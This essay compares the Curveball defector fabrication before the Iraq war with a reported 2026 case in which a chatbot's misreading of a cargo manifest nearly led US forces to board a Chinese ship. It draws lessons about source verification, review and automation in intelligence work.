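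The most serious challenge came from the CIA's own operations officers. In the autumn of 2002 one of their division heads asked a German official over lunch whether the CIA could meet Curveball. The official replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing his story.

In December, officers from the division argued about this with WINPAC analysts at a meeting run by an assistant to the CIA's deputy director. A WINPAC analyst defended Curveball because research, some of it online, had confirmed his technical details. One of the doubters later recalled answering that Curveball had probably found them online too. The assistant deferred to WINPAC.

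This challenge had most of what a challenge needs, including senior people, a specific objection and a hearing. It failed partly because the burden of proof fell only on the doubters, who had to show that Curveball was lying. WINPAC had also based its own assessments on his reports, so deferring to it let one side decide the argument.

### How one source became four

On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that three Iraqi defectors had described the mobile laboratories. Eight days later Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the laboratories, citing four sources: an eyewitness, who was Curveball, and three others who supported his account.

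Powell had tried to challenge the intelligence himself. He and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters before the speech and removed claims that seemed weak. They kept the claim about the laboratories, which is understandable, because three more sources would normally satisfy a minister who asks what supports an eyewitness's account.

But the supporting sources were poor. One of them, an Iraqi major, came to American intelligence through an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his earlier report on the laboratories, so analysts kept using it. Another source, an asylum seeker, provided a single report on mobile production and withdrew it in October 2003. The WMD Commission concluded that virtually all of the American intelligence on the mobile plants had come from Curveball.

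Better record-keeping would have helped more here than better judgement. If the DIA had attached its notice to the major's report, anyone who opened the report would have seen that he was a fabricator.

### The warnings before Powell's speech

In late January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany told headquarters that the Germans could not verify Curveball's reporting, and urged great care before using it in public. On 4 February the doctor who had met Curveball read a draft of Powell's speech and wrote about his doubts to a senior officer on the CIA's Iraq task force. The officer replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but added that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. The Senate Intelligence Committee published the exchange in 2004.

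The division head says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, in a phone call the night before the speech. Both men denied receiving such a warning. Whoever is right, the CIA had no procedure requiring the speech to reflect doubts about the agency's main witness, so the objection depended on Tenet remembering a late-night phone call.

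The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, although the officer's remark about the war may suggest that politicians had dictated the intelligence. The Commission's mandate did not cover how policymakers used those judgements. Even without such pressure, someone who believes that a decision has already been made may put less effort into challenging the evidence for it.

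### How the CIA found out

The invasion gave the CIA access to people and places it had not been able to reach, but its first conclusions were wrong. In May 2003 the CIA and the DIA presented trailers found in Iraq as the strongest evidence so far of a hidden biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, later concluded that Iraq had built the trailers to make hydrogen.

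CIA officers also checked Curveball's biography and found that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the mobile plants. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting in May, more than four years after the first report. According to the WMD Commission, analysts who had pressed for a reassessment had to leave WINPAC. In 2011 Curveball admitted to the Guardian that he had made the story up.

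### What the public knows about the Chinese ship

The evidence about the ship is much weaker than the evidence about Curveball. Lillis and Cohen's CNN story of 18 September 2026 relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage separating what each source confirmed.

| Claim | Who supports it |
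|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

Some retellings blur these differences. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the error, but according to CNN, that analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake.

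Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii. Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, says only that the original intelligence came from the Pacific command. The difference matters for any inquiry because a second headquarters would have had its own managers and possibly its own rules on AI.

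### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined that intelligence with open-source information and secret signals intelligence from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

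If CNN's account is right, the error arose when the chatbot interpreted the manifest and the intercepted messages, so a challenger would have had to compare its answer with those sources to find the error. Validating the sources might have found nothing wrong, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the manifest was forged or that an intercepted message was a deception.

It is unclear whether anyone had tested the chatbot for this kind of work, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying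 AI output.

Central oversight was also short of staff. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 only three of the office's ten authorised posts were filled, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). There is no evidence that a fully staffed office would have examined this chatbot, so the vacancies do not explain the error.

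Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a well-tested chatbot's reports of them could be mostly false, as with the alerts for attack orders. An analyst who received such a report had good reason to read the manifest again.

None of the accounts names a manager or editor who reviewed the report before it circulated. A reviewer may have missed the error, or the analyst may have been able to send the report out without review.

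Later readers had even less chance of catching the mistake. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander would normally assume that such a report had been through the usual process. If it also referred to both open sources and intercepts, he could easily have thought that two kinds of intelligence agreed, when a single chatbot had interpreted them together.

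### How officials stopped the operation

Just before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This challenge worked because they went back to the evidence instead of only rereading the finished report.

The public accounts leave out why the commanders examined the underlying intelligence. If commanders always do so before boarding a foreign ship, a routine check caught the error, though very late. If they looked only because one officer happened to be curious, the operation might have gone ahead on another day. The accounts also leave out whether the commanders learned about the AI before or after they doubted the cargo. If they learned about it first, a label on the report might have prompted the check days earlier.

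The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement. A similar false alarm happened in 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. This is only mildly reassuring, because an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been far more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port. The 1993 case also shows that American intelligence could be badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without AI.

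### Was it automation bias?

The analyst made a commission error, but nobody has published the facts needed to tell whether it came from automation bias. These include the chatbot's record on similar questions, whether the analyst checked the manifest, and how much time they had.

The commanders' mistake is harder to describe as automation bias. They apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so that cannot be why they trusted the finding. They trusted a standard report from a military analyst, as they presumably had many times before with good results. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them AI was involved.

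In Curveball's case, confirmation bias seems a better explanation, because WINPAC's analysts treated evidence against him as Iraqi deception. The same bias could have affected the ship report, since an analyst or a commander might have found nuclear cargo easy to believe during a war with Iran that was partly about nuclear weapons. But the public accounts contain no evidence of what either expected.

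### Official responses and inquiries

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, according to ynet and Schuler. US Central Command, whose area covers the Middle East, also did not immediately answer questions about the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Within days, three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. They wanted the departments' inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts and to publish more of their findings. The senators relied on press reports of the ship episode, so their letter does not independently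 confirm it.

The senators blamed a policy of putting fast adoption ahead of governance. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 fits that description, with promises to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and a goal of giving AI models to three million staff. But no public evidence connects the strategy to this analyst's choice of tool. The senators also criticised President Trump's revocation of President Biden's AI memorandum, NSM-25, but that happened on 5 June, probably after the episode, so it is unlikely to have been the cause.

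Their letter also cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike at Minab, in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report on an investigation into a strike, apparently the same one, that hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The two central failures in that report were a missed note from a human analyst and computer systems that did not share information. If the ship investigation goes ahead, it should also consider whether the chatbot was only part of the problem.

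At least one senior officer had been cautious before CNN published its story. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, appears in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), published at the end of May. Nothing public indicates whether he knew about the ship by then.

### What automation added to an old kind of failure

| | Curveball | The Chinese ship |
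|---|---|---|
| Time from first report to action | About three years to Powell's speech | Not public, but probably days or weeks |
| What readers knew about the source | That he was an eyewitness, but not that people doubted him | Apparently not that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Access to the original evidence | The CIA could not question him until March 2004 | American databases held at least some of it |
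| Known checks before action | Several, nearly all based on the same reports | One, based on the underlying intelligence |
| Apparent support | Three more human sources | Open sources and intercepts that one chatbot had combined |
| Who found the error | CIA officers, after the invasion | Officials, shortly before the boarding |
| Quality of the public evidence | Official inquiries with access to documents and witnesses | One news investigation with four anonymous sources |

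The largest difference is speed. Curveball's story passed through German interviewers, American reporting officers, WINPAC analysts and a national estimate before it reached Powell. The people who handled it mostly failed to stop it, but the delay gave the doctor, the division head and the station in Germany time to object. In 2026 one analyst with a chatbot apparently did the work of a translator, a researcher and a report writer, each of whom might have raised doubts.

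Curveball also gave people more reasons to be suspicious than a chatbot does. He drank, he was hard to handle, and a German official called him crazy over lunch. A chatbot's answer usually has the same calm tone whether it has misread a manifest or read it correctly, and nobody in the chain of command can hear doubts from a colleague who has met it. The second use of AI probably made the error even harder to notice, because it removed any clumsy wording that might have shown that the author did not understand the cargo.

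But the chatbot's error was much easier to correct. Officials who doubted its report could check the intelligence it had used, and they apparently settled the question before the boarding party reached the ship. The CIA could not settle its questions about Curveball until after the invasion of Iraq, and only once Germany had changed its mind. Automation may therefore shorten both the time an error takes to reach a commander and the time needed to disprove it, provided that someone keeps the original evidence and thinks to check it.

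The number of checks mattered less than what the checkers could see. Several offices approved Curveball's claims, but they all relied on the same reports from the same man, so their checks were far from independent. In the ship case, the only known check succeeded by going back to the evidence. That success does not show that one late check is enough, because the officials had very little time left and the accounts do not show that anyone was required to look.

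Two famous cases also can't show how often either kind of failure happens. The ship became news because someone caught the mistake and four people were willing to talk about it. If a false AI-assisted report had led to a less visible decision, such as putting an innocent company under surveillance, the public might never have heard of it. The senators also asked investigators to look for other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting that the government has not disclosed. Extending that search to ordinary intelligence reports would give a better idea of how common such errors are.
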